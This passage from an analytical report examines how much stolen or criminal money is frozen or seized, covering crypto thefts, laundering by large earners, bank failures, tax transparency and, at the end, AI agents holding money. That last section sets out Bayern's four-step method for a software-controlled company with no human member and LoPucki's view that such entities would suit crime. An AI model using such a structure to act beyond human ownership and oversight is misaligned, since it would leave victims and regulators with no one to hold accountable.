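| Date in 2025 | Traceable | Untraceable | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
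| 21 April | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

The untraceable share fell in March, presumably because investigators found some of the funds they had lost track of, then more than tripled in a month. Novaknown cites a later report that more than $1 billion had become untraceable, which would be at least two thirds of the theft. The frozen share stayed below 4 per cent in all three updates, even though investigators could follow most of the money for the first two months.

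If the Binance money follows the same pattern, its traced share will fall substantially over the next year. Its frozen share should fall less, because frozen tokens can't move.

Novaknown argues that Binance did better than Bybit because of the coins involved, not because anyone responded better. The evidence mostly supports this, although Ripple's experience suggests that much more of the Binance money would have escaped if the response had been an hour slower.

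Other thefts of coins without an issuer resemble the Bybit theft. Investigators and Binance froze about $7 million, or 2 per cent, of the $330 million in bitcoin that a thief took from an elderly American, according to CryptoSlate's *ZachXBT reveals $7M of the OG holder's stolen Bitcoin was frozen*.

In 2022 hackers stole $100 million from Harmony, a service for moving coins between blockchains. They put the money through a mixing service and then left it untouched for months, according to The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack*. When the money began to reach exchanges, Binance and Huobi froze $1.4 million of it, CoinDesk's *Binance and Huobi Freeze $1.4M in Crypto Tied to Harmony Bridge Theft* (2023) reports. Elliptic's chief executive presented the freeze as a success for the industry, although it amounted to 1.4 per cent of the stolen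 money.

### Fortunes that the police seized years later

In the largest recoveries of bitcoin, the authorities gained access to the secret keys years after the crime and took whatever was still in the wallets. Nobody had frozen the coins early on.

| Case | What the criminals took | Time until the main freeze or seizure | Share frozen or seized | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3bn | Under an hour | 45% | Token issuers |
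| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5bn | Days | 4% | Exchanges and other services |
| Bitfinex, 2016 | 119,754 bitcoins | 5½ years | 79% | Tracing to exchange accounts, then keys in an online file |
| Silk Road (James Zhong), 2012 | About 50,000 bitcoins | 9 years | About 95% | A payment to an exchange, then a house search |
| Qian Zhimin, 2014–2017 | Investments from 128,000 people | 1 year for the devices, about 4 for the coins | Unclear; 61,000 bitcoins seized | Checks on a house purchase, then a house search |
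| LuBian and Prince Group, 2020 | 127,426 bitcoins | Under 5 years | 99.9% | Access to keys, unexplained |

The coins stolen from the exchange Bitfinex were worth about $72 million in 2016. American agents traced some of them through a darknet market to exchange accounts connected with Ilya Lichtenstein, and obtained warrants to search his online accounts. One of those accounts held an encrypted file with the keys to more than 2,000 addresses. The agents decrypted the file in early 2022 and seized over 94,000 bitcoins, by then worth $3.6 billion.

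Most of the stolen coins had never left the wallet where the thief first put them. Lichtenstein and his wife, Heather Morgan, had spent years laundering the other 25,000 or so, a fifth of the total. Investigators found the rest by tracing those coins.

In September 2012, James Zhong exploited a flaw in the payment system of Silk Road, the drug market, to steal bitcoins then worth roughly $600,000. According to CNBC, he later sent a payment worth about $800 to an exchange that had recorded the account holder's identity, and investigators connected the payment to the theft. In November 2021 they searched Zhong's house and found the keys to 50,676 bitcoins, some of them on a small computer in a popcorn tin. The coins were worth $3.4 billion at the time.

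The denominator for the 95 per cent in the table includes about 3,500 bitcoins that Zhong gained in 2017. Part of the Bitcoin network split off that year, and every holder received a matching amount of a new currency, which Zhong exchanged for bitcoin.

Qian Zhimin ran an investment fraud in China and fled to Britain with the proceeds in bitcoin. The British investigation began with ordinary anti-money-laundering checks, when Qian's assistant tried to buy expensive houses in London and the two could not explain where the bitcoin had come from. The police searched their rented house in October 2018 and took computers and other devices, but did not find all 61,000 bitcoins until 2021. Qian avoided arrest until April 2024 and pleaded guilty in September 2025, when the coins were worth about £5 billion.

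The share of Qian's bitcoins that the police seized can't be estimated reliably. Much of the money from the fraud had gone back to investors as supposed returns, and the bitcoins had multiplied in value since Qian bought them. So the police could have seized enough to cover all the victims' losses and still have missed a large part of the coins.

In October 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had control of 127,271 bitcoins, worth about $15 billion, and asked a court to confiscate them. They said the coins belonged to Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, and charged him with running fraud compounds staffed by forced labour.

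Two months earlier, the blockchain analysis firm Arkham had identified the same coins as the proceeds of a theft from LuBian, a Chinese bitcoin-mining business. Someone had emptied LuBian's wallets in December 2020, when the coins were worth $3.5 billion. LuBian's software had generated the wallets' secret keys with too little randomness, so anyone who understood the flaw could have guessed them. The prosecutors described LuBian as part of Chen's operation, but did not explain who had taken the coins in 2020 or how the American government got the keys. China's national computer virus centre has accused the United States of carrying out the theft.

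The 99.9 per cent figure compares the coins the United States holds with the coins that left LuBian, not with Prince Group's earnings from fraud, which nobody outside the group knows.

Police who obtain the keys to a wallet normally get everything in it, which is why the recovered shares in these cases are so high. Without the keys, they usually get almost nothing unless the coins reach an exchange. Few cases are therefore close to the average recovery rate.

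Tracing alone has never given the police control of a bitcoin wallet. It helped to identify the suspects in the Bitfinex and Silk Road cases, but only because an exchange had a record of who its customer was. A property purchase helped to identify Qian.

Permanent confiscation is also slow. Larry Harmon ran Helix, a mixing service that handled more than $300 million in cryptocurrency between 2014 and 2017. He pleaded guilty in August 2021, but the court did not order forfeiture of the seized property until his sentencing in November 2024, according to the IRS's *U.S. obtains legal title to $400 million in assets tied to Helix*. The government ended up with more than the total value Helix had processed, probably because the price of bitcoin had risen so much.

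### How much is recovered across all thefts?

The security firm PeckShield has estimated each year how much cryptocurrency hackers and fraudsters took, and how much of it someone froze or recovered.

| Year | Taken | Frozen or recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.61bn | $675m | 26% |
| 2024 | $3.01bn | $489m | 16% |
| 2025 | $4.04bn | $335m | 8% |

The fall over these years is partly due to the Bybit theft. Without it, the share for 2025 would be about 11 per cent. The 2023 share is also a poor guide to what the authorities can do, because some hackers gave the money back. The person who stole $197 million from the lending service Euler Finance returned almost all of it within a few weeks, after negotiating with the company. That money may account for more than a quarter of the year's recoveries.

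A rough calculation for 2026 gives a much higher share. TRM Labs estimates that North Korea stole $7.4 billion of cryptocurrency in the year to the end of October, and Chainalysis attributes almost 90 per cent of the year's hacking losses to North Korea, which would put total losses at about $8.2 billion. The $2.85 billion frozen after the Binance theft is 35 per cent of that, before counting any other freezes. The rise from 8 per cent is due to that one theft, and the share could easily fall back next year if hackers take mostly ether again.

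Even these rates apply only to crimes that a victim reports, which gives investigators about the best start they could have. The 45 per cent frozen in the Binance case is close to the 50 per cent in FinCEN's programme for fraud victims, and may be near the most that can be frozen in cryptocurrency cases too.

### How much of all illicit cryptocurrency?

Thefts are only a small part of illicit cryptocurrency. One way to estimate a frozen share for the whole is to start with the stablecoin issuers. The compliance firm AMLBot found that Tether froze about $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2025, and Circle about $0.1 billion. Chainalysis' latest totals for illicit volume in those three years add up to about $257 billion:

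3.4 billion ÷ 257 billion = 1.3 per cent

This is close to the official estimates for ordinary criminal money, though that may be a coincidence. The calculation leaves out bitcoin and other coins that the police seized. Adding the $15 billion from Prince Group would raise the share to 7 per cent, although those coins were worth far less when the thief took them in 2020. The true share could also be much lower than either figure, because Chainalysis counts only the illicit money it has recognised.

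Tether's freezes also show how unusual the Binance response was. In one night the company froze more than half as much as it had in the previous three years.

The result looks different when compared with the wealth that criminals still hold. In October 2025 Chainalysis estimated that more than $75 billion on public blockchains was linked to crime. Criminal organisations and thieves it had identified held about $15 billion of this directly. The other $60 billion or so was in wallets that had received a significant part of their money from those groups and thieves. Chainalysis said it had helped authorities around the world seize $12.6 billion over the years.

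Dividing the seizures by the sum of the seizures and the remaining balances gives:

12.6 ÷ (12.6 + 75) = 14 per cent

12.6 ÷ (12.6 + 15) = 46 per cent

The first calculation counts all the connected wallets as criminal, which is too strict because some of their owners may have received the money innocently. The second leaves out every connected wallet, which overstates the police's success. Both leave out money that criminals have already converted into ordinary currency and spent, as well as seizures made without Chainalysis's help. Both also add together coins valued at different years' prices.

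Still, they suggest that the authorities may have taken a sizeable share of the identified criminal wealth that stayed on public blockchains, even though the authorities stop only a small part of each year's flow. Coins on a blockchain are exposed in the same way as any other savings, and one mistake by the holder is enough to lose them.

### Why the famous cases mislead

News reports and police announcements mostly cover solved cases. If thieves commit 100 thefts of equal size, and the police recover 90 per cent of the money in four of them and nothing in the rest, the overall recovery rate is 3.6 per cent. A reader who hears only about the four solved cases would think it was 90 per cent.

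Yearly totals are less selective, but they depend on victims reporting their losses. LuBian noticed the theft but never announced it publicly. According to Arkham, it sent more than 1,500 small payments to the thief's addresses with messages asking for the money back. Anyone could have read these messages on the public ledger, yet the theft reportedly went unnoticed by the public for more than four and a half years. Chainalysis originally estimated that thieves took about $0.5 billion in all of 2020. Including the LuBian theft would have made that total about eight times as large.

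If the prosecutors are right about who owned the coins, LuBian had a good reason not to report the theft. Silk Road also had good reason not to report Zhong's theft. Criminals seldom report thefts by other criminals, so these thefts are probably among the least likely to appear in the totals. Although both of these came to light, we can infer little from them about how many others there are.

Recovery rates are also biased in the other direction, because unsolved cases can still be solved. The recovery rate for the Bitfinex theft was almost zero in 2021 and 79 per cent a year later. The low rates for recent thefts are therefore provisional. The bitcoin and ether from Binance that nobody can freeze today might still be in a wallet in 2035, and could be recovered if someone finds the keys.

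But some stolen fortunes stay missing. Hackers took about 647,000 bitcoins from the exchange Mt. Gox between 2011 and 2014, almost twice as many as the authorities seized in the Bitfinex, Silk Road, Qian and LuBian cases combined. American prosecutors named two suspects in 2023, but nobody has recovered most of the coins.

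## Does a larger fortune attract more attention?

A larger fortune probably attracts more attention, but size alone seldom exposes it quickly. Criminals who make little can spend it on food and rent, while those who make a lot have to put most of it into banks, buildings or companies, where other people may notice it. Yet very large sums passed through Danske Bank, TD Bank and the Malaysian state fund 1MDB for years, and insiders, journalists and a drug investigation seem to have played a larger part in exposing them than their size did.

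### Who has too much to spend?

UNODC's 2011 study includes a model of the cocaine trade that estimates how much money traffickers have left after ordinary spending. The model assumes that each trafficker spends as much as an average resident of the same country, and that any income above that amount is available for laundering. For the United States in 2009, the threshold was about $41,300 a year.

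The average American street dealer earned less than that, and so would have had nothing to launder. UNODC estimated that 680,000 retail dealers shared profits of $26.1 billion, or $38,400 each. But a few dealers earn far more than the rest. UNODC had no data on their incomes, so it assumed that profits varied in the same way as the sizes of about 31,000 small cocaine seizures. On this assumption, 24 per cent of retail dealers earned more than the threshold, and their surplus came to 51 per cent of all retail profits. For wholesalers, whose incomes are larger and more unequal, the surplus was 83 to 90 per cent.

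UNODC then extended the model to the rest of the world:

Wholesale: $27.7 billion available for laundering ÷ $30.2 billion of profits = 92 per cent

Retail: $25.1 billion ÷ $54.3 billion = 46 per cent

A Chicago crack gang's accounts from around 1990 provide a check that does not depend on seizures. UNODC used them to estimate incomes in the larger organisation the gang belonged to. Of about 5,400 paid members, only the top 120 earned more than the $20,000 a year that UNODC allowed for living costs. This 2 per cent therefore had all the surplus, which was 56 per cent of the organisation's total pay.

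The model implies a simple formula for each person:

share available for laundering = 1 − (living costs ÷ income)

The table applies it to four incomes, first with the American threshold and then for someone who spends five times as much.

| Yearly income | Surplus with ordinary spending | Surplus with five times the spending |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 17% | 0% |
| $200,000 | 79% | 0% |
| $1 million | 96% | 79% |
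| $10 million | 99.6% | 98% |

The right-hand column matters because many criminals spend heavily. *Understanding the laundering of organized crime money* (Levi and Soudijn, 2020) describes offenders who spend much of their cash in casinos, nightclubs and brothels. A dealer who earns $200,000 could avoid laundering altogether this way, but $10 million would be too much to spend like that.

UNODC's 92 per cent is still probably too high an estimate of the share that wholesalers launder. Some hide cash at home, where police searches occasionally find millions behind false walls or under floorboards. Others use cash to pay accomplices or finance the next shipment, so the money stays among criminals. The contrast between wholesale and retail is more reliable than either percentage, because it depends only on the fairly safe assumption that wholesalers earn much more per person than retailers.

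### What large earners buy

Reporting rules also draw more attention to large sums than to small ones. Many monitoring rules apply only above a threshold, such as 10,000 pounds, euros or dollars, because lawmakers assumed that launderers handle large sums. Berry and Gundur (2024) point out in *Financial Risk Management Strategies of Illicit SMEs* that when a street dealer spends a few hundred dollars on food or clothes, the money enters the legal economy and nobody asks questions.

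Property is the most obvious of the few kinds of asset that can absorb a large sum at once. In 2023 a suspected member of an international laundering network bought 16 new flats in London for £24.7 million without a mortgage, according to the National Crime Agency's *Two more suspected international money launderers lose £55m to the NCA*. Another suspected member owned a building on Oxford Street, one of London's busiest shopping streets. Both agreed to give up most or all of the assets the agency was pursuing. Authorities in Singapore had already recovered about 3 billion Singapore dollars (£1.75 billion) from the wider network.

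The best evidence on what offenders buy comes from the Netherlands. Kruisbergen, Kleemans and Kouwenberg (2014), in *Profitability, Power, or Proximity*, examined 150 police investigations of organised crime and found 1,196 properties and companies in 124 of them. The median case had five of these assets, and the largest had 117. Offenders mostly bought homes, shops, bars, restaurants and transport firms in the country where they lived or the one they came from. Only a few cases included shares in companies the offenders had no other connection to.

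These purchases give investigators more places to start. In one Dutch case, a cannabis trafficker's group had six shops that sold indoor growing equipment. An undercover officer bought two kilos of cannabis at one of them, and the police then arrested several suspects and seized the shop's accounts. More than half of the companies in the study had some link to crime beyond the money that paid for them.

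The study can't show how many offenders own shares, because the police may be better at finding houses and bars. The police had investigated all of its cases, and the researchers chose them partly for the amount of information in the files. Levi and Soudijn make a related point about confiscation records, which are full of cars, boats and jewellery. These possessions may have attracted the investigators, in which case the records are poor evidence about rich criminals who live quietly. A later study of 30 Dutch cases, *Money talks*, finds no major differences between online and traditional offenders in how they spend and invest, but it too relies on criminal investigations.

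Large earners also need more help. Levi and Soudijn divide offenders into those who have little use for laundering, those who do it themselves and a much smaller group who hire others to do it. Complicated schemes often depend on professionals from outside the criminal's usual circle, each of whom learns something about the money. Ferwerda argues that criminals will pay relatively high prices for laundering services because they eventually need them to spend their proceeds.

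Finally, investigators have more to gain from a large fortune. A complicated financial inquiry may take as much work for £100,000 as for £10 million, so agencies with limited staff have good reason to choose the larger target. In British law, unexplained wealth orders, which require people to show how they paid for their property, apply only to assets worth more than £50,000. Soudijn and Reuter (2019), in *Cash and carry*, add that governments like AML controls because the controls may reach high-level dealers who never touch the drugs.

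### Three failures

If large sums forced themselves into view, banks and regulators should have stopped the flows in the table early. They did not.

| Case | Sum | Period | What seems to have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danske Bank, Estonia | About $160 billion in payments, not all criminal | 2007–2016 | A senior employee, then journalists |
| TD Bank, United States | Over $670 million moved by three laundering networks | 2019–2023 | Probably a drug-money investigation |
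| 1MDB, Malaysia | Over $4.5 billion taken from the fund | 2009–2015 | A business partner's former employee, then journalists |

Danske Bank's Estonian branch served companies and individuals from outside Estonia, many of them Russian. These customers moved about $160 billion through American banks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted when it pleaded guilty. That averages roughly three quarters of Estonia's GDP a year. The Local gives a total of about 200 billion euros for 2007 to 2015. Nobody has established how much of either amount was criminal.

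In 2007 Russia's central bank warned Danske that payments of billions of roubles a month, for goods that did not seem to exist, could be connected with money laundering. Estonia's financial regulator criticised the branch the same year and again in 2009. By 2012 it was also telling its Danish counterpart that the branch had a disproportionate share of Estonia's business with foreign customers. So the size of the business attracted attention, but the bank assured the regulators that its checks were strict, and the payments continued.

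In December 2013 a senior employee at the branch reported that customers were using shell companies and false documents. Danske's head office sent auditors, who confirmed within days that some of the files were false or incomplete. One auditor called the situation a "fire raging". The public learned about the scandal mainly from the Danish newspaper Berlingske, which in 2017, ten years after the first warnings, began publishing articles based on leaked records.

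Large sums are easier to overlook in a bank that handles trillions. From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, or $18.3 trillion, out of automatic monitoring, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* Nearly all of that money was presumably lawful. The three known laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, equal to about 0.004 per cent of the unmonitored volume.

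Regulators and TD Bank's own auditors had also raised concerns about its monitoring, but the monitoring remained "effectively static", ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports. One network moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards, or about 0.01 per cent of the money moved, according to Morristown Minute's *TD Bank Faces $1.8 Billion in Penalties*.

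The court case does not show what first led investigators to TD Bank, but it was most likely the case of Da Ying Sze of New York, who pleaded guilty in 2022 to organising the laundering of $653 million, much of it drug money. Fortune (2024) identifies his scheme as one of the three in which TD Bank admitted a role. Sze's plea came more than two years before the bank's, so investigators probably followed the drug money to the bank.

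American prosecutors say that officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund, between 2009 and 2015. Xavier Justo, who had worked for an oil company that did business with the fund, kept many of the company's emails and documents when he left in 2011. The journalist Clare Rewcastle Brown obtained them and published the story in February 2015. That July, the Wall Street Journal reported that almost $700 million had reached the personal bank accounts of Najib Razak, the prime minister.

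In 2009, New York newspapers were already writing about the nightclub bills of Jho Low, the financier at the centre of the case. He later bought a yacht for about $250 million. People could see that Low was rich, but they didn't know where the money came from. Once they did, the yacht and other expensive purchases were comparatively easy to find. By mid-2024 the United States had returned to Malaysia, or helped it recover, about $1.4 billion. That is almost a third of what was taken, and a far larger share than is usually recovered from criminal money.

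### Why size was not enough

An insider supplied the decisive evidence in two of the three cases, and journalists made it public. The third case seems to have come to light through an inquiry into something else. Size partly explains the presence of insiders, because a scheme that moves billions needs many employees, agents and business partners. These cases support the argument about helpers better than the arguments about thresholds or monitoring, because the banks' controls failed.

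To attract attention, a sum also has to look large for its owner. Levi and Soudijn observe that bankers may become suspicious when customers with modest jobs suddenly handle large amounts. A payment of $10 million would stand out in a cleaner's account but not in a state investment fund's. Shell companies make oversized payments harder to spot, because a bank that knows little about a company's business can't easily judge whether a payment is too large for it.

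Wealth can also make people less willing to act. Danske's foreign customers produced more than half of the Estonian branch's profits. Najib's government replaced Malaysia's attorney general during the 1MDB investigation, and the new one cleared him. Courts convicted Najib only after he lost an election. Levi and Soudijn mention a Dutch municipality that was reluctant to pursue a cannabis grower whose legal business employed dozens of people.

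These three cases are famous because the controls failed, so they don't show how often the controls fail. Large sums do sometimes attract attention as the law intends. Police said the Singapore investigation drew on suspicious transaction reports and on forged documents that customers had used to explain their wealth. But the three failures do show that even a very large fortune isn't always exposed quickly.

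### When banks have to report everyone

New rules can make wealth far more visible even if its size doesn't change. Before 2014, a tax authority that wanted information about a foreign account usually had to ask for it and give grounds for suspicion. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which countries began to apply in 2016, banks identify foreign customers and report their balances and income every year, and the information goes automatically to the customers' home countries.

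Parrinello (2026) reviews the results in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, written for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre. Before the reforms, owners failed to declare more than 90 per cent of offshore financial wealth. In Denmark, the new system may have closed about 70 per cent of the tax gap on this wealth. If the undeclared share fell in proportion, it would have fallen from about 90 per cent to 27 per cent. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* similarly estimates that offshore tax evasion has fallen by a factor of about three in ten years.

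The amount of offshore wealth did not fall after the reform, and Boas, Collin and colleagues find that it is still concentrated in tax havens. But tax authorities began receiving names and balances without having to suspect anyone first. This is strong evidence that visibility depends on what institutions have to report as well as on how much a person owns.

Denmark has a capable tax authority, so other countries may have gained less. The wealth that tax havens report is still about 40 per cent below estimates of what they hold. Parrinello also cites research that found no response to the reform in havens that enforced it weakly. Some owners moved their money into assets that banks do not report, and about 9 per cent of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property.

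The new data also contain some of the best evidence against the idea that larger fortunes are easier to attribute. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other legal entities held only 3 per cent of the reported accounts but 48 per cent of the wealth. Individuals held the other 97 per cent of accounts and 52 per cent of the wealth. The average entity's account was therefore about 30 times as large:

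(48 ÷ 3) ÷ (52 ÷ 97) = 30

Tax authorities that shared their figures could match between 82 and 96 per cent of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer. Denmark and Britain could identify the true owners of only 60 per cent of entities that mainly hold investments. Some of these entities may have innocent owners, and the comparison does not follow the same person at different levels of wealth, but the larger accounts were harder to link to a person. The leaked bank records are consistent with this, since the very richest households owned much of the hidden wealth.

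### The risk of holding on

Time may matter as much as size. Suppose the owner of a hidden fortune has the same chance p of losing it every year. The chance of losing it within n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of loss | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Years until loss is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 69 |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 34 |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 7 |

The calculation assumes that the owner loses everything at once, that the risk never changes and that surviving one year is no evidence about the next. The last assumption is doubtful, because some owners are much more careful than others. Suppose that one owner in ten has a yearly risk of 10 per cent and the other nine have none. The average risk in the first year is still 1 per cent, but after 20 years only 9 per cent of owners have lost their fortunes, compared with 18 per cent in the table. The figure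 is lower because the risk falls only on the careless tenth, most of whom have lost their fortunes by then.

Other changes raise the risk over time. New laws can expose old accounts, as automatic exchange did, and better tracing can expose old payments on a blockchain. The American government took both the Zhong and LuBian hoards years after the thefts.

The same formula applies to helpers. If ten people know about a fortune and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent in the first year and 87 per cent within ten years. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that helpers act independently, although those who work together may keep quiet or confess together. But the example shows why a fortune that needs many people is much harder to hide for long, even if each of them is fairly reliable.

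None of this conflicts with a confiscated share of about 1 per cent, which compares what courts take with a year's criminal proceeds, not with savings. The risk to savings depends on how much criminals have saved:

yearly risk to savings = amount confiscated in a year ÷ criminal wealth held

Suppose criminals earn 1,000 euros a year and courts confiscate 10, all from savings. If criminals hold only 100 euros, they lose 10 per cent of their savings every year, and a typical fortune is more likely than not to be confiscated within seven years. If they hold 3,000 euros, the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent, and most owners keep their fortunes until they die. The amount confiscated is 1 per cent of income in both cases. Nobody knows how much wealth criminals hold, so we can't tell from the official figures which case is closer to the truth.

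Cryptocurrency balances are public, so they allow a rough estimate of the yearly risk that criminal savings will be frozen or seized. Tether and Circle froze an average of about $1.13 billion a year between 2023 and 2025. Chainalysis linked $15 billion of balances to crime when it counted only direct holdings, and $75 billion when it also counted indirect ones. Dividing the freezes by these balances gives a yearly risk of about 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The true risk to savings could be lower, because issuers often freeze money that thieves are still moving, or higher, because the calculation leaves out bitcoin that police seized.

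The risk of being noticed is greater than the risk of losing the money. Levi and Soudijn cite a study of 102 Dutch confiscation cases in which prosecutors claimed €61.9 million, courts ordered offenders to pay €27.5 million and the state collected €11.3 million, or 18 per cent of the amount claimed. If the authorities took 18 per cent of every fortune they pursued, and fortunes as a whole lost 1 per cent a year, the authorities would be pursuing about 5.5 per cent of fortunes each year. An owner would then have a 43 per cent chance of being pursued within 10 years and a 68 per cent chance within 20. These chances are probably somewhat too high, because prosecutors' claims can include money that the offender has already spent.

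## What happens when no human owns the money?

A bank that follows the rules should refuse to open an account for software with no human behind it. If such software gets money anyway, a court can confiscate the money without a defendant, provided the authorities can reach it and link it to a crime. But the authorities would have no owner to arrest, and arrests often lead investigators to more money and suspects. Nobody has tested this, because every AI agent publicly known to hold money seems to have a person or company behind it.

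### Why the owner has to be human

FATF's definition of a beneficial owner assumes that every chain of companies ends with a human being. LoPucki (2018) points out in *Algorithmic Entities* that the definition does not account for software-controlled companies.

Under FATF's standards, if no person owns or controls enough of a company to count as its beneficial owner, the bank identifies a senior manager instead. If the bank can't complete its checks, it should refuse the account and consider filing a suspicious transaction report. An AI agent that applied honestly for an account might therefore bring itself to the authorities' attention.

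EU law also counts only a "natural person" as a beneficial owner, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). The EU's new rulebook will apply from 10 July 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *AML Update*. Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) explains that the rulebook counts anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of a company, or controls it in another way, as a beneficial owner. In high-risk sectors the threshold may fall to 15 per cent. At the 25 per cent threshold, a company with five unrelated shareholders who hold 20 per cent each could have no beneficial owner without being suspicious.

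The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* requires a company that cannot determine its beneficial owner to explain why and to give the details of its senior managers. *Directive (EU) 2024/1640* requires the national register to record that the company has no known beneficial owner. Under the older rules, registers generally list the senior managers as the owners. The change would let officials search for companies with no known owner, although most results would be ordinary businesses with many small shareholders. A company with no human owner and no human managers could not truthfully complete the filing.

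The United States has moved in the opposite direction. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The rule took effect on 14 August (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete the information that Americans had already submitted. Foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report their foreign owners.

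Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) warns that the law could apply to American companies again. Their exemption is only a regulation, which a later government could replace. For now, the situation is close to the one LoPucki described in 2018, when probably no American state made companies disclose their beneficial owners.

Under a separate 2016 rule, which the August rule left in place, a company that opens an account at an American bank must still name anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of it and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company may have no owner to name, but it must always name a human who runs it. How well this check works depends on the bank, and many firms in the shell-company experiments asked for no identification at all.

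### Can a company have no members?

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software could control an American limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC, known as its members, are not personally liable for its debts. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal contract, under which the company acts as the software decides.
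3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The software is still not a legal person, but the company is, so the company can own property, make contracts and go to court. No human has a say in its decisions.

Under a model law that a number of states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change, and notes that Virginia's law has no default time limit. If a court required an LLC to have members, two LLCs could own each other. A dissolved company still exists legally while somebody winds up its affairs, which can take years.

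The lawyer Matt Scherer disagrees. New York's law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so he argues that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. According to Bayern, Scherer also expects courts to reject the idea as absurd. Bayern replies that a definition cannot override the sections of a law that expressly allow companies to exist without members. For example, some states let lawyers create companies and keep them "on the shelf" until they find a buyer.

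Bayern seems to be right about the definitions, but lawmakers wrote those sections to cover a gap before a company's first member joins or after its last one leaves. A judge could reasonably refuse to apply them to a company that will never have another member.

No court appears to have ruled on the question, which The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, describes as new to the courts. Registries have not clearly accepted the idea either. A registration would prove little, because LLCs do not normally have to file their operating agreements and founders do not have to announce that they have left. A few memberless companies run by software could already exist without any official knowing.

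LoPucki accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. LoPucki expects companies controlled by software to do best in crime, because software has no body to imprison and this advantage over human competitors is greatest there. A company would also give the software an identity to trade under. One country could not solve the problem alone, because companies can easily move to another legal system. For example, India requires human directors, but many other countries do not.

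LoPucki thinks disclosure of beneficial owners is probably the best way to detect these companies. A company would have to admit that software controls it or commit fraud by naming a false owner. The police could then question the person named, and investigators report that people who pose as owners usually confess. If the impostor had dealt with the software only by email, a confession might not lead the police to the software's creator, but they would still learn that the declared owner was false.

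### New laws for AI companies

American states disagree about whether company law should accommodate AI. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) found that several had changed their laws to accommodate businesses run entirely by computer code. Since then, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. These bans may not affect Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is a company.

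*Ohio House Bill 469*, a bill introduced in Ohio, would void any appointment of an AI system as a company's manager and prevent AI from owning bank accounts or digital assets. An AI system's assets would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". That would give almost all AI money a human owner in law. But the police would still have to find that person, and the developer, the deployer and the operator may be three different people.

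Delaware, where many American companies register, may create a type of company for AI agents to run. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal form would make an agent's conduct traceable and give its victims someone to sue. They warn that the business will otherwise move offshore. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that both have an interest in the plan, because Patibanda-Sanchez would run it and Nay's firm is helping to design it. Legislators will not consider it before 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware.

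The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would allow companies to operate without human managers but not without owners. Each company would have exactly one owner, called a member, and would dissolve if it lost that member. The member's name would be on the public record. One AI company could not be the member of another, so two of them could not own each other. The agent would have to document its actions, and the member would have to be able to switch it off.

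However, the trial would be open only to members that are Delaware companies or similar bodies, so the public record of an AI company would name another company rather than a person. The state would have a human contact, but that person might not own the company.

### AI agents that already hold money

AI agents can already spend cryptocurrency from their own wallets, and some can use bank accounts. Publicly known agents have earned little, and each has had a person or company behind it.

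| Agent | Who set it up | Earnings | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal, 2024 | Andy Ayrey, a researcher | Gifts worth over $1 million on paper | Ayrey |
| Anthropic's office shop, 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | A loss of about $200 | The two companies |
| Andon FM radio stations, 2026 | Andon Labs | Unclear | Andon Labs |
| Manfred, 2026 | Justice Conder of ClawBank | None reported | Probably Conder |

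Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on social media. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and strangers later sent it tokens of a joke cryptocurrency that it had promoted. The tokens soared in value, but what it received was closer to donations than to business income, and Ayrey kept control of the wallet. The office shop was a more realistic test. An AI agent ran it for about a month, starting with around $1,000, and lost about a fifth of the money.

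Manfred has the strongest claim of any agent to own itself. In spring 2026 ClawBank, which builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that Manfred had formed its own company. Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, reports that it obtained a federal tax number, an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The company is registered in Ohio, and Conder planned to let Manfred trade cryptocurrency, according to JBizNews.

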